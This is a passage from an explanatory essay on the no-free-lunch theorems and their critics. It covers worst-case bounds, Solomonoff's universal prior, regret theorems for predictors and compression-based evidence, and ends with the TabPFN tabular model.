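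But A and B win on different sorts of target. On each of the 44 targets where A wins, at least six of the eight kinds share a label. Most of the targets where B wins are evenly split between tasty and not. Suppose that every number of tasty kinds from 0 to 8 is equally likely, and that all arrangements of a given number are equally likely. If five of the six tried kinds are tasty, each untried kind is tasty with probability 75%, so A has an expected error of 25% and B of 75%. This prior is block uniform, which means that no search algorithm beats any other under it. Block uniformity is not enough to make learners tie, because a learner can benefit from knowing how common each label is, whereas a search algorithm needs to know where the good values are.

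Wolpert agrees that no scientist would prefer B's method, and that targets on which B wins are hard to produce. He sees cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, in which people judge a theory by data collected after it was proposed. Scientists argue about whether to favour smooth functions or models with few parameters, but nobody disputes the prior behind held-out tests, even though nobody has managed to write it down. He also speculates that A could beat B by a wide margin on some targets without B ever beating A by as much, which might eventually justify cross-validation.

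Sterkenburg and Grünwald think a good reason already exists. They analyse a simplified version of cross-validation that trains c candidate algorithms on half of N examples and keeps the one with the lowest error on the other half. The chosen algorithm's expected error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln c / N), whatever distribution the examples come from. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, this bound is 2.6 percentage points. By the same calculation, the expected error of anti-cross-validation is within 2.6 points of the worst candidate's.

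Both results are correct. In large problems, where ordinary and off-training-set error are almost equal, every learner has an expected error of about 50% under the uniform prior. The bound then implies that, in expectation, the best of the 1,000 candidates can beat chance by at most about 2.6 points, and the worst can fall below chance by at most the same amount. A still gets close to the best candidate and B to the worst, but under this prior those two candidates hardly differ in performance.

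Wolpert also objects that the guarantee holds the target fixed and averages over training sets, while a scientist has one training set and doesn't know the target. In his 1996 paper he shows that low training error, a large training set and a hypothesis class of small Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension (a measure of how many different labellings the class can produce) do not together make low off-training-set error probable.

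Suppose someone proposes in advance that all bowls are tasty, then tries 20 kinds and likes them all. If the rule were right only half the time, the chance of this would be about one in a million. The guarantee is that a good training score and a bad rule are very unlikely to occur together. But under the uniform prior, a run of 20 tasty kinds is always luck, and the next untried kind is still as likely to be bad as good. The theorem concerns the chance that the rule is bad given that its score was good, which nobody can derive from the guarantee without a prior. Wolpert is right about the logic, but only someone already certain of the uniform prior would attribute such a run to luck.

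### The worst-case theorem

Textbooks often use the name "no free lunch" for a different theorem, which needs no prior over targets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take it from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's 2014 textbook. With two labels, any learner that receives at most half as many examples as there are inputs has an expected error of at least 1/4 for some target and distribution of inputs, although another learner makes no errors there. This is the ordinary error, measured over all inputs. The first learner's error is also at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. *Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) gives a version for p labels, where the bound of 1/4 becomes (p − 1)/(2p), or about 47% for 19 labels.

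The proof for N examples uses 2N equally likely inputs and no others. The learner sees at most N of them, so at least half of the test falls on inputs it has never seen. Averaged over all ways of labelling the 2N inputs, it gets half of the unseen ones wrong, so its average error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At least one labelling must then give it an average error of 1/4 or more, and a learner that always answers with that labelling makes no errors on it. The constants 1/8 and 1/7 follow because an error can't exceed 1. If the error reached 1/8 with probability below 1/7, its average would be below 1/7 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4.

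The proof uses a uniform average, but the conclusion doesn't depend on how likely any target is. This theorem is much weaker than the uniform-average theorem, though. It shows that every learner fails on some target, but not that all learners perform equally well, and a learner's failures might all be on targets that never occur. The argument against self-improvement starts from the claim that no algorithm beats another on average, which only the uniform-average theorem supports.

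Learning theory's positive results are compatible with the worst-case theorem. A hypothesis class is the set of functions a learner may choose from, and empirical risk minimization chooses the one with the fewest errors on the training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that the chosen function's expected error exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most √(ln|F| / (2N)), where |F| is the number of functions in the class and N is the number of training examples. For a million functions and 100,000 examples, the bound is 0.8 percentage points.

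If the class contains every two-valued function on the inputs and N is half the number of inputs, the bound becomes √(ln 2), or about 0.83. This is useless because random guessing has an error of only 0.5. A small class keeps the bound low, but its best member may fit the target poorly. If the cubic is the target in the 19-label example, even the best straight line is wrong on 16 of the 19 inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues describe this as a choice between the dangers of overfitting, where a learner does much worse on new data than on its training data, and underfitting, where it does badly even on the training data. Theory can rule out either one, but apparently not both.

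The positive results also depend on how the examples are drawn. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), the standard theory allows any distribution of examples, but the distribution must stay fixed and the draws must be independent. They mention drug discovery as a field that breaks this condition, because testing compounds is expensive and researchers choose the few they test. The tested compounds are therefore not representative of those the learner will have to make predictions about.

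### Uneven inputs

The worst case in the textbook theorem makes many inputs equally likely, which is rarely true of real data. Suzuki and Wang replace the number of inputs with an effective number, the exponential of the Rényi entropy. Rényi entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and each value of its order α gives a different measure. For equally likely inputs, the effective number is the number of inputs. For uneven ones, it is usually smaller. At order 1/2, it is the square of the sum of the square roots of the probabilities. If one kind of oatmeal makes up 93% of all bowls and the other seven kinds make up 1% each, the effective number at this order is (√0.93 + 7√0.01)², or about 2.8 instead of 8.

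In the new version, the learner receives at most N examples, as before, and the effective number of inputs is at most 2N. The learner still fails for some target and some distribution that meet this condition, with the same constants as before. Someone who knows that the effective number is far below the actual number of inputs can rule out the textbook's worst case, and may need far fewer examples than half the inputs. The theorem's limit on learning gets weaker as the inputs get more uneven. But the proof applies the old theorem to a smaller set of equally likely inputs, so it doesn't show how hard any particular uneven distribution is.

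Suzuki and Wang also prove that a number of examples roughly proportional to the effective number is enough to prevent overfitting. The result covers any deterministic learner that ignores the order of its examples, however large its hypothesis class. The bound is very loose in small cases. For the eight kinds of oatmeal, their formula requires over 800 million examples to guarantee with 95% confidence that training error and true error differ by less than 0.1. The bound limits only this difference, so a learner that is wrong on half of its training data and half of all new data satisfies it. Suzuki and Wang concede that estimating the entropy of real data takes at least as many examples as learning does, so nobody can use their theorems to explain why a particular large model works.

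### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the no-free-lunch theorems apply to "data-only" learners, which turn data into guesses with no other input. Many standard methods also need a model, such as a hypothesis class or a Bayesian prior. Empirical risk minimization, for example, can't make predictions without a hypothesis class. The theorems show that each combination of method and class fails in some situations, but the method is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as the class allows. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is unreasonable to ask more of a general tool.

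They support this with the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of Hume. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. A baker relies on what she knows about ovens and a sailor on what he knows about tides, and neither has to show that nature as a whole is regular. On this view, Wolpert is wrong to ask users of an algorithm to defend a prior over all possible problems, and should instead defend his own uniform prior.

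Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that this defence leaves the choice of model in need of justification. That justification will rest on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own, and so eventually leads back to Hume's problem. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise argues that a method can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification. Deep learning also fits the scheme poorly. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so the hypothesis class expresses hardly any bias. Much of the bias seems to come from the training procedure, which tends to find particular solutions among the many that fit the data.

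This defence is harder to make for a self-improving system, because such a system has to choose its own models. If it chooses them by applying a fixed rule to its data, the whole system is a data-only learner, and the theorems apply to it even if they don't apply to the tools it uses. Choosing models by their success on past problems doesn't change this, because Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument covers that kind of learning too. The system must therefore start with some bias that it did not learn.

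Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves stronger negative results, also without a prior. His learners see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each bit before it appears. A method succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. The method and the bits seen before that point then determine the rest of the sequence. Since there are only countably many finite strings of bits (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), each method succeeds on only countably many sequences. It fails on uncountably many, too many for any numbered list to contain.

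A more lenient standard allows mistakes as long as their share of all predictions shrinks to zero. Each method then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these still form a topologically meagre set. Belot explains the idea with a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a sequence. A set is meagre if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it. She can do this here by adding bits that the method predicts wrongly until at least half of its predictions so far are wrong.

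These results are stronger than the textbook theorem, which establishes only one failure for each learner. But when Belot calls the failures "incomparably more common", he means among all logically possible sequences, not among those that anyone encounters. One method goes through a list of all the sequences that computer programs can generate and predicts with the first that fits the data so far. It eventually succeeds on every sequence in the list, although there are only countably many of them. No program can carry out this method, because it would have to determine which programs stall before producing a full sequence. Any method that a program can carry out fails on some sequence that another program can generate, such as the one in which every bit is the opposite of what the method predicts.

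Belot's results also conflict with the slogan that all learners are equal. For any method and any sequence s on which it fails, a new method can predict the bits of s for as long as the data match s, and copy the old method once they don't. The new method succeeds on s and on every sequence where the old one succeeded, so it is strictly better. This gain doesn't change a uniform average over sequences, because a single sequence has probability zero. Repeating the step gives an endless series of learners, each strictly better than the last, although every one still fails on uncountably many sequences.

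## What changes when simple problems are assumed more likely

Counting functions gave no reason to prefer the line f(x) = x to the cubic that passes through the same three points. Most people prefer the line because it is simpler, and in 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned that preference into a prior over problems. His prior gives a function a higher probability if a shorter computer program can produce it. This is the best-known attempt at an inductive bias that favours no particular field, so it is a good test of how much the no-free-lunch theorems depend on the uniform prior.

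### The universal distribution

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) explains description length with two strings of a million bits. "One million ones" describes the first completely. The second records a million coin tosses, and its shortest description is probably about as long as the string. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the function's values at every point of X. The program is given X and Y, so describing them doesn't add to its length.

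The universal distribution gives each function f a weight of 2^(−K(f)), so each extra bit in the shortest program for f halves the weight. The programming language must not allow one complete program to be the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights add up to at most 1. Dividing them by their total turns them into probabilities. Tossing a coin for each bit of a program and running the result gives almost the same distribution, because a particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−20). Everitt and colleagues use this to justify the prior, arguing that if some unknown program generates the objective function, it is more natural to spread probability evenly over programs than over functions.

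The two priors give very different weights to random functions. There are 2^1000 functions that give one of two labels to each of 1,000 inputs, but at most 2^990 programs of 990 bits or fewer. So at most one function in 1,024 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than its full list of labels. The uniform prior therefore puts nearly all its weight on functions with no pattern that a program could use.

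Under the universal distribution, suppose that the function labelling every input 1 has a 20-bit program, and that the instruction "print the following 1,000 bits" takes 15 bits. A random program starts with that instruction with probability 2^(−15), so the jumbled functions together have about that weight. The constant function has a weight of 2^(−20), which is 1/32 as much. After the learner sees 30 inputs, all labelled 1, the constant function keeps its whole weight, but only one in 2^30 of the jumbled functions still fits. The constant function is then about 34 million times as likely as all the jumbled ones together. Jumbled functions keep a share of this prior, but the share does not grow with the number of possible inputs, and a few dozen observations of a simple pattern make it negligible.

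### A free lunch for classification

Lattimore and Hutter use a version of this prior to prove that classification has a free lunch. The inputs are all n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and the learner sees the labels of all but k of them. For fixed k and large enough n, some learner has an expected error below 1/2 on the k inputs whose labels it has not seen.

The learner predicts 1 everywhere if all the labels it has seen are 1. Otherwise it predicts whichever constant, 0 or 1, has the lower expected error over the remaining functions. The expected errors of the two constants add up to 1, so the lower one is at most 1/2. When all the labels seen are 1, the function with label 1 everywhere has probability at least some fixed δ, however large n is. The probabilities of the other 2^k − 1 functions that fit the data shrink towards zero as n grows. For large n the learner is therefore almost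 always right in this case, which pulls its average error below 1/2.

Lattimore and Hutter rightly call this result "extremely weak". If δ is one in a million, the proof guarantees only that a learner given almost every label will have an error about half a millionth below chance.

If simple problems are more likely, a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its training data can do well, provided that the data are well chosen. For example, suppose the inputs are the 16 strings of four bits and the label is the first bit. If the learner trains only on the first eight strings, from 0000 to 0111, every label it sees is 0. The simplest function that fits is probably 0 everywhere, which is wrong on all eight remaining inputs. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes into the training set, the learner will very likely find the right rule.

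A counting argument shows why random selection helps. Suppose the target has a 50-bit program and each of a million inputs enters the training set with probability 1/2. The learner will pick a function with a program of at most 50 bits, and there are at most 2^50 of those. A function that disagrees with the target on 70 or more inputs fits the data only if none of those inputs is in the training set, which has probability at most 2^(−70). The chance that any such function fits the data is therefore at most 2^50 × 2^(−70), or about one in a million. Otherwise the learner is wrong on fewer than 70 of the roughly 500,000 unseen inputs.

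This guarantee uses no prior, but it depends on the target having a short program. The same count gives no guarantee for a jumbled target, whose shortest program has about a million bits.

### Solomonoff's error bound

Solomonoff induction applies the same idea to a sequence of bits that arrive one at a time. Every program starts with a weight of 2^(−length) and gives a probability for the next bit. The forecast is the weighted average of these probabilities. After each bit, the method multiplies each program's weight by the probability it gave to the bit that occurred.

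The main guarantee is that, over a whole sequence, the total logarithmic loss of the weighted average of all the experts exceeds any one expert's total loss by at most the logarithm of 1/weight, which is the length of that expert's program. Sterkenburg (2026) gives the one-line proof in *Solomonoff Induction*. The average gives any sequence at least as much probability as the expert's weight times the expert's own probability for it, and taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives the bound.

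Suppose a 100-bit program prints the whole sequence. As an expert, that program has no loss, so Solomonoff induction loses at most 100 bits in total, even if the sequence never ends. It loses at least 1 bit whenever it gives the true bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so it makes at most 100 mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter point out that we can't tell from the bound when the mistakes will come. If a computable rule generates the bits partly at random, no forecaster can avoid some loss, but Solomonoff induction's expected loss exceeds the best possible forecaster's by at most about the complexity of the rule.

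One of the experts that Solomonoff induction combines always forecasts 50:50. If that expert's program is 15 bits long, Solomonoff induction loses at most 15 bits more than the expert on any sequence, even real coin tosses. If a 100-bit program prints a million-bit sequence, the 50:50 expert loses a million bits on it and Solomonoff induction loses at most 100. Averaged evenly over all million-bit sequences, the 50:50 expert still loses less, because nearly all of them lack structure, but the average difference is at most 15 bits. Under logarithmic loss, then, a forecaster can favor structured sequences with only a small, bounded extra loss.

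### What a rival predictor has to know

The classical bound is of little use against a rival with a long program. A weather model that contains a century of measurements could have a program of billions of bits, and the bound would then guarantee only that the universal predictor loses to it by no more than billions of bits. Ebtekar and colleagues deal with this by giving the universal predictor a second tape, q, which holds all the information already available, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. A program can then refer to the measurements by their address instead of containing them.

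Their regret theorem compares this predictor with any rival program p on any data x:

loss of the universal predictor − loss of the rival ≤ (information in p about x, beyond what q provides) + a constant.

The information in p about x is the number of bits by which the universal predictor's loss would fall if it were also given p. With p, the universal predictor would do at least as well as the rival, up to a constant, because it could run p. The rival's lead over the universal predictor without p is therefore at most the information in p about x, plus a constant.

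Suppose the data are the win-or-loss results of next season's 1,000 football matches. A rival whose code contains the results has 1,000 bits of information about the data, so it can lead by up to 1,000 bits. A rival whose code contains a million random digits has a much longer program, but the digits contain no information about the results, so they give it no lead. The classical bound would allow the second rival a lead of more than a million bits.

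A companion theorem rules out creating such information from nothing. Suppose an r-bit program reads q, tosses coins and writes a new predictor. The new predictor's expected information about the unseen data, beyond what q contains, is at most r bits plus a constant. It can gain more by chance, but each extra bit at least halves the upper bound on the probability of doing so.

This applies to any process that rewrites a predictor without collecting new data, whether an engineer or the predictor's own code does the rewriting. But both theorems use a benchmark with unlimited computing time, and real systems fall far short of it. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with infinite computation someone in 1960, or perhaps even Plato, could have discovered the transformer, the design behind current language models. So a real system can improve a great deal by computing more, or more cleverly, before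 it reaches this limit.

The theorem holds for every sequence and assumes no prior over the data, but it guarantees only that no available rival will do much better than the predictor, and both may do badly. It also holds only for logarithmic loss. If the predictor must guess 0 or 1 and the loss counts its mistakes, some sequence makes every guess wrong. Either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 is right at least half the time on that sequence, although neither rule contains any information about it. Ebtekar and colleagues note that no computable expert could predict this sequence and that it is hardly natural. They suspect, but have not proved, that a modified bound holds for other losses.

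### Why simplicity helps search less

For search, Everitt and colleagues prove that the universal distribution offers a free lunch whenever the search space X is large enough. Their proof uses needle-in-a-haystack functions, which are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. The function with its needle at the first point has a short program, whose length does not depend on the size of X. But there are |X| possible needle positions and at most |X|/2 programs of log₂|X| − 1 bits or fewer, so at least one needle function needs a longer program. In a large space, these two functions therefore have different probabilities although they take the same values equally often. This violates block uniformity, the condition under which all search algorithms perform equally well. If the first function's program is 30 bits long, any space of more than about 2.1 billion points is large enough. A longer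 proof gives the same conclusion when performance is measured by the number of evaluations needed to find the maximum.

The free lunch is small in one respect, because the expected number of evaluations needed to find the maximum still grows in proportion to |X| for every search algorithm. For an algorithm that a computer can run, the proof uses a short program that simulates the algorithm on every possible function and outputs one on which it finds the maximum last. This program is only slightly longer than the algorithm's code, however large X is. The probability of the function it outputs therefore stays above a positive bound that doesn't depend on the size of X, and the algorithm needs |X| evaluations on that function.

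A second proof covers even algorithms that no computer can run. Suppose the instruction "put a 1 at the following position and 0 everywhere else" takes 20 bits. About one random program in a million starts with it, and the bits that follow are equally likely to name any position. On these needle functions, no algorithm can find the 1 in fewer than (|X| + 1)/2 evaluations on average. With a trillion points, the average over all programs is therefore at least about 477,000 evaluations. Random search needs about 500 billion on the needle functions, so this bound does not rule out an algorithm that is a million times faster overall.

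Everitt and colleagues consider the linear growth mainly of theoretical importance, because the constant in the first proof is of the order of 2^(−100) if the algorithm's code has 100 bits. With that constant, the bound is below one evaluation for any space smaller than about 10^30 points. For a 60-city travelling salesman problem, which has about 7 × 10^79 tours, the bound is about 5 × 10^49 evaluations. But an average that large could come from a single function with a probability of 2^(−100), even if the algorithm found the maximum within a thousand evaluations on every other function.

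Needle functions show why simplicity helps prediction more than it helps blind search. Suppose a function is 0 at all but one of a million points, and the position of that point, the needle, is unknown. The function is very simple, with a program of about 20 bits plus a constant, compared with about a million bits for a jumbled function. Someone who predicts 0 everywhere is wrong only at the needle. Someone searching for the needle still needs about 500,000 evaluations on average, because the search has to find the one exception that a predictor can ignore.

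Search also has to use some evaluations to learn about the function instead of testing the point that looks best so far, and it ends after finitely many steps, which leaves less time to use what it has learned. Everitt and colleagues conclude that search needs some criterion other than simplicity, but they don't know what it should be. A baker can search her oven's dial efficiently because neighbouring settings give similar loaves, and it would not be enough for a short program to describe how the loaf depends on the setting.

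### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language, but any general-purpose language can run programs from another through an interpreter, so measures of complexity in two languages differ by at most the length of an interpreter. This constant hardly matters for long sequences, but it can determine which of two short ones counts as simpler. Writing out any function from 19 inputs to 19 labels takes about 81 bits, whereas an interpreter may take thousands. It is therefore possible to design a language in which the cubic has a one-bit name and the line has a long one. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2015 proof by Leike and Hutter that a suitable choice of language can give the sequences of any fixed length any desired probabilities.

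Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the second tape can hold interpreters for every language the learner has access to. Using one of them then takes only the few bits of its address, and people who prefer different languages can agree on one minimal machine to read the tape. This does not show that the available languages suit the world, and Ebtekar and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure the world has any structure at all. They claim only that we can't write a predictor that does much better with the information we have.

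A more general objection is that every prior can be described as a preference for simplicity. If a function has probability 1/1,024, some code gives it a 10-bit name, and the most probable functions get the shortest names. A prior that favoured the most jagged dials would give them the shortest names, so they would be "simple" in its code. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and stop appealing to absolute simplicity. They instead favour whatever is accessible, meaning whatever a short pointer can retrieve from the information at hand. For example, "Text of Hamlet" points to the whole text for someone who knows the play.

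Sterkenburg doubts that the success of Solomonoff's predictor depends on simplicity. The predictor eventually gets every computable pattern right because it gives some weight to every expert, and any other positive weights would do the same. He also shows that generating the programs by flipping a biased coin gives the same family of predictors, although a program's probability then no longer depends only on its length.

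He is right about the long run, but the weights determine how long it takes to get there, because the loss bound is the logarithm of 1/weight. The weights also cannot all be equal. Infinitely many programs share a total weight of at most 1, so all but finitely many must have a weight below any given positive level. Only finitely many programs have any given length, so the weights must approach zero as programs get longer. Some preference for short programs is therefore unavoidable in any language, though this leaves open which short programs to favour.

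### Whether the prior begs the question

Wolpert describes Lattimore and Hutter's work as an attempt to refute the no-free-lunch theorems. He says the work simply assumes a particular prior, and that the theorems allow algorithms to perform differently under it. His logic is correct, but Lattimore and Hutter do not dispute the theorem. They prove a version of it themselves and then argue that its uniform prior is unreasonable, because under it 1,000 years of blue skies would be no reason to expect another blue sky tomorrow.

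Their alternative also rests on an assumption, that the problems we meet come from something like a computer program. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as he knows, nature is not hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians. But showing that every prior is an assumption is not enough to support the argument against general self-improvement, which depends on the uniform prior or another under which all algorithms tie. Wolpert does not defend any such prior.

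Even when all functions are weighted equally, a learner that favors simple functions can lose very little accuracy on the functions where it does worse than chance. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) considers functions that give a yes or no answer for seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 128 combinations of inputs and 2^128 functions. Both a neural network and a learner restricted to simple functions beat chance on the simpler targets. Suppose a learner makes no errors on any function with a program of 40 bits or fewer, a gain of 50 percentage points over guessing. At most one function in 2^88 is that simple. The learner's average over all functions must still equal chance, so it does worse than chance on the others by an average of less than 2 × 10^(−25) percentage points. Someone who thinks simple targets are even slightly more common than the uniform prior implies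 should prefer this learner to guessing.

### A method that no computer can run

No program can carry out Solomonoff induction, for the same reason that no program can carry out the method in Belot's setting that tries every computable sequence in turn. No computable substitute can match it either, by an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam. As in Belot's setting, for any computable predictor, some program generates a sequence that goes against its predictions at every step. The predictor then loses at least 1 bit per step, while a rival that contains this program loses nothing.

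Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's argument only because it is incomputable. A program can produce estimates that converge to the predictor's forecast, but nobody can tell how close the current estimate is, and the next may be worse. Sterkenburg points out that anyone using the method has to decide when to stop. If a program can follow the stopping rule, the resulting predictor is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it.

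Ebtekar and colleagues treat the method as an ideal to measure real systems against. They note that it can be crudely approximated by running all programs in parallel and halving a program's share of the computing time for each additional bit of length. This approximation is competitive with every expert that is both short and fast, but it is impractical because a 50-bit expert would run about 10^15 times slower than on its own.

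Sterkenburg thinks that even the ideal, Solomonoff induction, gives very little guidance. Any predictor that runs on a computer counts as an approximation to it for some choice of universal machine. He cites a dilemma posed by the philosopher Sven Neth. Defenders answer the worry that predictions depend on the choice of language by saying that different versions of the predictor end up agreeing when a computable rule generates the data. They also point to approximations, because the ideal itself is incomputable. But two approximations need not end up agreeing, so the defenders can't give both answers at once. Sterkenburg says the advice to approximate the ideal then amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, which hardly requires the mathematics.

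He concludes that every learner that can actually run has a restrictive bias and fails on some computable patterns. This follows from Putnam's argument and doesn't contradict the regret theorem, which concerns a predictor nobody can run. But the sequence that defeats a given predictor is built from that predictor's own code, so a learner could be restrictive in this sense and still succeed in every field where people want predictions.

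Sterkenburg applies the same reasoning to neural networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* presents evidence that networks with random weights tend to compute functions that a standard compression method can shorten. He finds this interesting, but thinks comparing it to Solomonoff's universal prior adds little. He thinks the useful question is which kinds of data such a bias is appropriate for.

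## Evidence that real problems share structure a single learner can use

Sterkenburg's question about which kinds of data suit a preference for simplicity is empirical. Under the uniform prior, no learner would do much better than chance on unseen inputs. Researchers have tested whether real problems fit that prior by compressing real datasets and running one learner on many unrelated ones. The results are strong evidence against the uniform prior, but they show less clearly how far the shared structure extends.

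### How far real data compress

The combined size of a compressed file and its decompression program is an upper limit on the data's Kolmogorov complexity, because together they reproduce the data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used the standard program bzip2 to compress a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 MB and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 GB. If every possible text collection of the original size were equally likely, the chance of one compressing as far as the reviews did would be below 10^(−1,000,000,000).

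That rules out the uniform prior, but a block-uniform prior could also produce compressible text if some letters were much more common than others. Goldblum and colleagues also compressed shuffled versions of the two datasets, to 837 MB and 9.69 GB. Under a block-uniform prior, the real order would be no more likely to compress well than a shuffled one, but the real text compresses to less than half the size of the shuffled text. The real speech compresses to only 14% less than the shuffled speech, although bzip2 probably misses much of the structure.

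These patterns are in the inputs, but a supervised learner also needs the labels to depend on the inputs in some fairly simple way. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues used trained classifiers to compress labels. Recording a label takes about as many bits as the classifier's logarithmic loss on it, so better predictions compress the labels more. Suppose a table has 100,000 rows and two equally common labels, and the classifier gives each correct label a probability of 80%. Recording the labels then takes about 32,000 bits instead of 100,000. Recovering them also requires the classifier, which might add 5,000 bits for its parameters and 20,000 for its code. The total is about 57,000 bits, and fewer than one in 2^42,000 random labellings has a description that short.

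Goldblum and colleagues did this with small neural networks on several public tables and with image classifiers on two photo collections. For most of the tables and both photo collections, the total was well below the length of a plain list of labels. They kept equal numbers of each label in the tables, so the savings there could not come from one label being more common. They also prove that if the labels are uniformly random, a classifier can almost never save many more bits than its own description contains. The savings are therefore strong evidence that the labels depend on the inputs.

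### An image network applied to tables

Goldblum and colleagues found evidence that datasets from unrelated fields share structure, so each may not need its own learner. They took tables from several fields, including advertisement clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per feature. They then trained a small convolutional network on the images. Convolutional networks were designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. The network predicted the labels of unseen rows well, even though the features in these images were placed next to each other arbitrarily.

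To explain this, Goldblum and colleagues use a bound like the one for empirical risk minimization, but with the length of the compressed network in place of the size of the hypothesis class. With 99% confidence, a network that compresses to 20,000 bits and is trained on a million rows has a true error at most 8.3 percentage points above its training error. They report that such bounds account for most of the networks' performance on the tables, and conclude that a preference for simple solutions explains nearly all of it.

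The experiment is good evidence that short descriptions can predict labels in several unrelated fields. It is weaker evidence about what networks tend to learn without restrictions, because the researchers forced the networks to be fairly simple by training only 250 to 2,000 adjustable dimensions and rounding the learned values. They also compared the image network only with chance, so the experiment doesn't show how much less accurate it is than methods designed for tables.

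### The preference for simplicity before and after training

Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences generated by short formulas. Each formula combines the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer, and the largest version of the model favoured simple sequences more than the smaller ones did. But GPT-3 had been trained on human text, so it may have learned this preference from the data.

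To separate the two, they generated 100,000 sequences of 100 bits each from GPT-2, an earlier model, with and without training. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces the sequence when repeated. Coin tosses averaged 98.36 and untrained models about 98.00, while trained models averaged between 46.34 and 60.81, depending on their size. With so many samples, the difference of 0.36 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But training lowered the average by at least another 37, so nearly all the preference for repetition in this test came from the data.

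Even the small initial preference lets an untrained network predict some sequences better than chance. Averaged over all 1,024 sequences of ten bits, the network completes exactly half correctly, as Wolpert's theorem requires. It completes more than half of the sequences that repeat a short block correctly, and fewer than half of the others.

Ebtekar and colleagues collect more recent work on where such a bias might come from. They cite a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Trying random settings until one fits the training data is therefore likely to produce one of these simpler functions, and in experiments, functions found this way have generalized well. Jacot (2026) proposes a different mechanism. Under certain assumptions, a measure of the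 magnitude of a deep network's parameters is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function.

Ebtekar and colleagues caution that narrow networks are related to short programs but not the same as them, and that nobody has shown that the bias extends to all short programs. They also say it is unclear whether practical training methods keep Jacot's measure small. They add that the ability to represent almost any function explains very little of a network's success, because even histograms have that ability.

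Simplicity for a network can also differ from simplicity for a computer program. A short program can repeat a step a million times, but a transformer does a limited amount of computation on each input. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers fail on some simple recursive problems, where the solution to each part depends on solutions to smaller parts. Transformers can therefore use a narrower range of structure than the universal distribution favours.

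### TabPFN and its designed prior

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) come unusually close to meeting Wolpert and Macready's demand for a stated structure. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, they describe training TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, only on artificial tables generated by a program they wrote. The program is in effect a prior over problems, since it is much more likely to generate some tables than others.

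To make a table, the program generates a random graph in which arrows lead from causes to effects. It puts random numbers in at the points with no causes and passes them along the arrows. Each arrow applies a function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree, and adds noise. The program picks some points of the graph as the table's columns and another as its label, and it may then distort or round the values or delete some of them. Each row starts from new random numbers.

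The network trained on about 100 million of these tables. For each table, it saw the labels of some rows and predicted the labels of the rest. After training, its parameters stay fixed. When a user supplies a real table, the network processes the labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels in one pass. Hollmann and colleagues describe the result as approximate Bayesian prediction under the prior that the generating program defines.

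They tested it on 29 real classification tables and 28 regression tables, in which the label is a number. None had more than 10,000 rows or 500 features. The strongest single competing method was CatBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The table below shows scores averaged over datasets, where the worst method on each dataset gets 0 and the best gets 1.

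| Test | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Classification, after tuning | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Regression, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Regression, after tuning | 0.968 | 0.875 |

These scores exaggerate small differences. If the best and worst methods on a dataset differ by two percentage points, a lead of 0.187 amounts to less than 0.4 points. The comparisons of running time and training data are easier to interpret. In classification, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and beat AutoGluon, a system that combines many methods, after AutoGluon had tuned itself for four hours. TabPFN also matched CatBoost with half as many training rows.

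An independent test gave similar results. Ye, Liu and Chao (2025), in *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2*, compared the same version with 26 other methods on 261 small and medium datasets. TabPFN was the best method on 25% of them, the runner-up on 14% and CatBoost on 9%. Ye and colleagues left out 27 datasets that the developers had used to choose among trained versions of the network. So real data played a part in selecting TabPFN, although it trained only on artificial data. The developers had also set the program's ranges to cover what they expected to find in real tables.

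A single prior, fixed in advance, therefore suits tables from many fields without any information about what the columns mean. We would expect this if tables about patients, customers and materials all record a limited number of causes acting through fairly regular functions. But the prior may not have caused all of the success. Ebtekar and colleagues describe how researchers trained networks on the output of random programs to approximate Solomonoff induction, and point out that such training still allows any behaviour on inputs outside the training data. The network's design must therefore supply some of the bias, in TabPFN as well.

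### Where TabPFN falls behind

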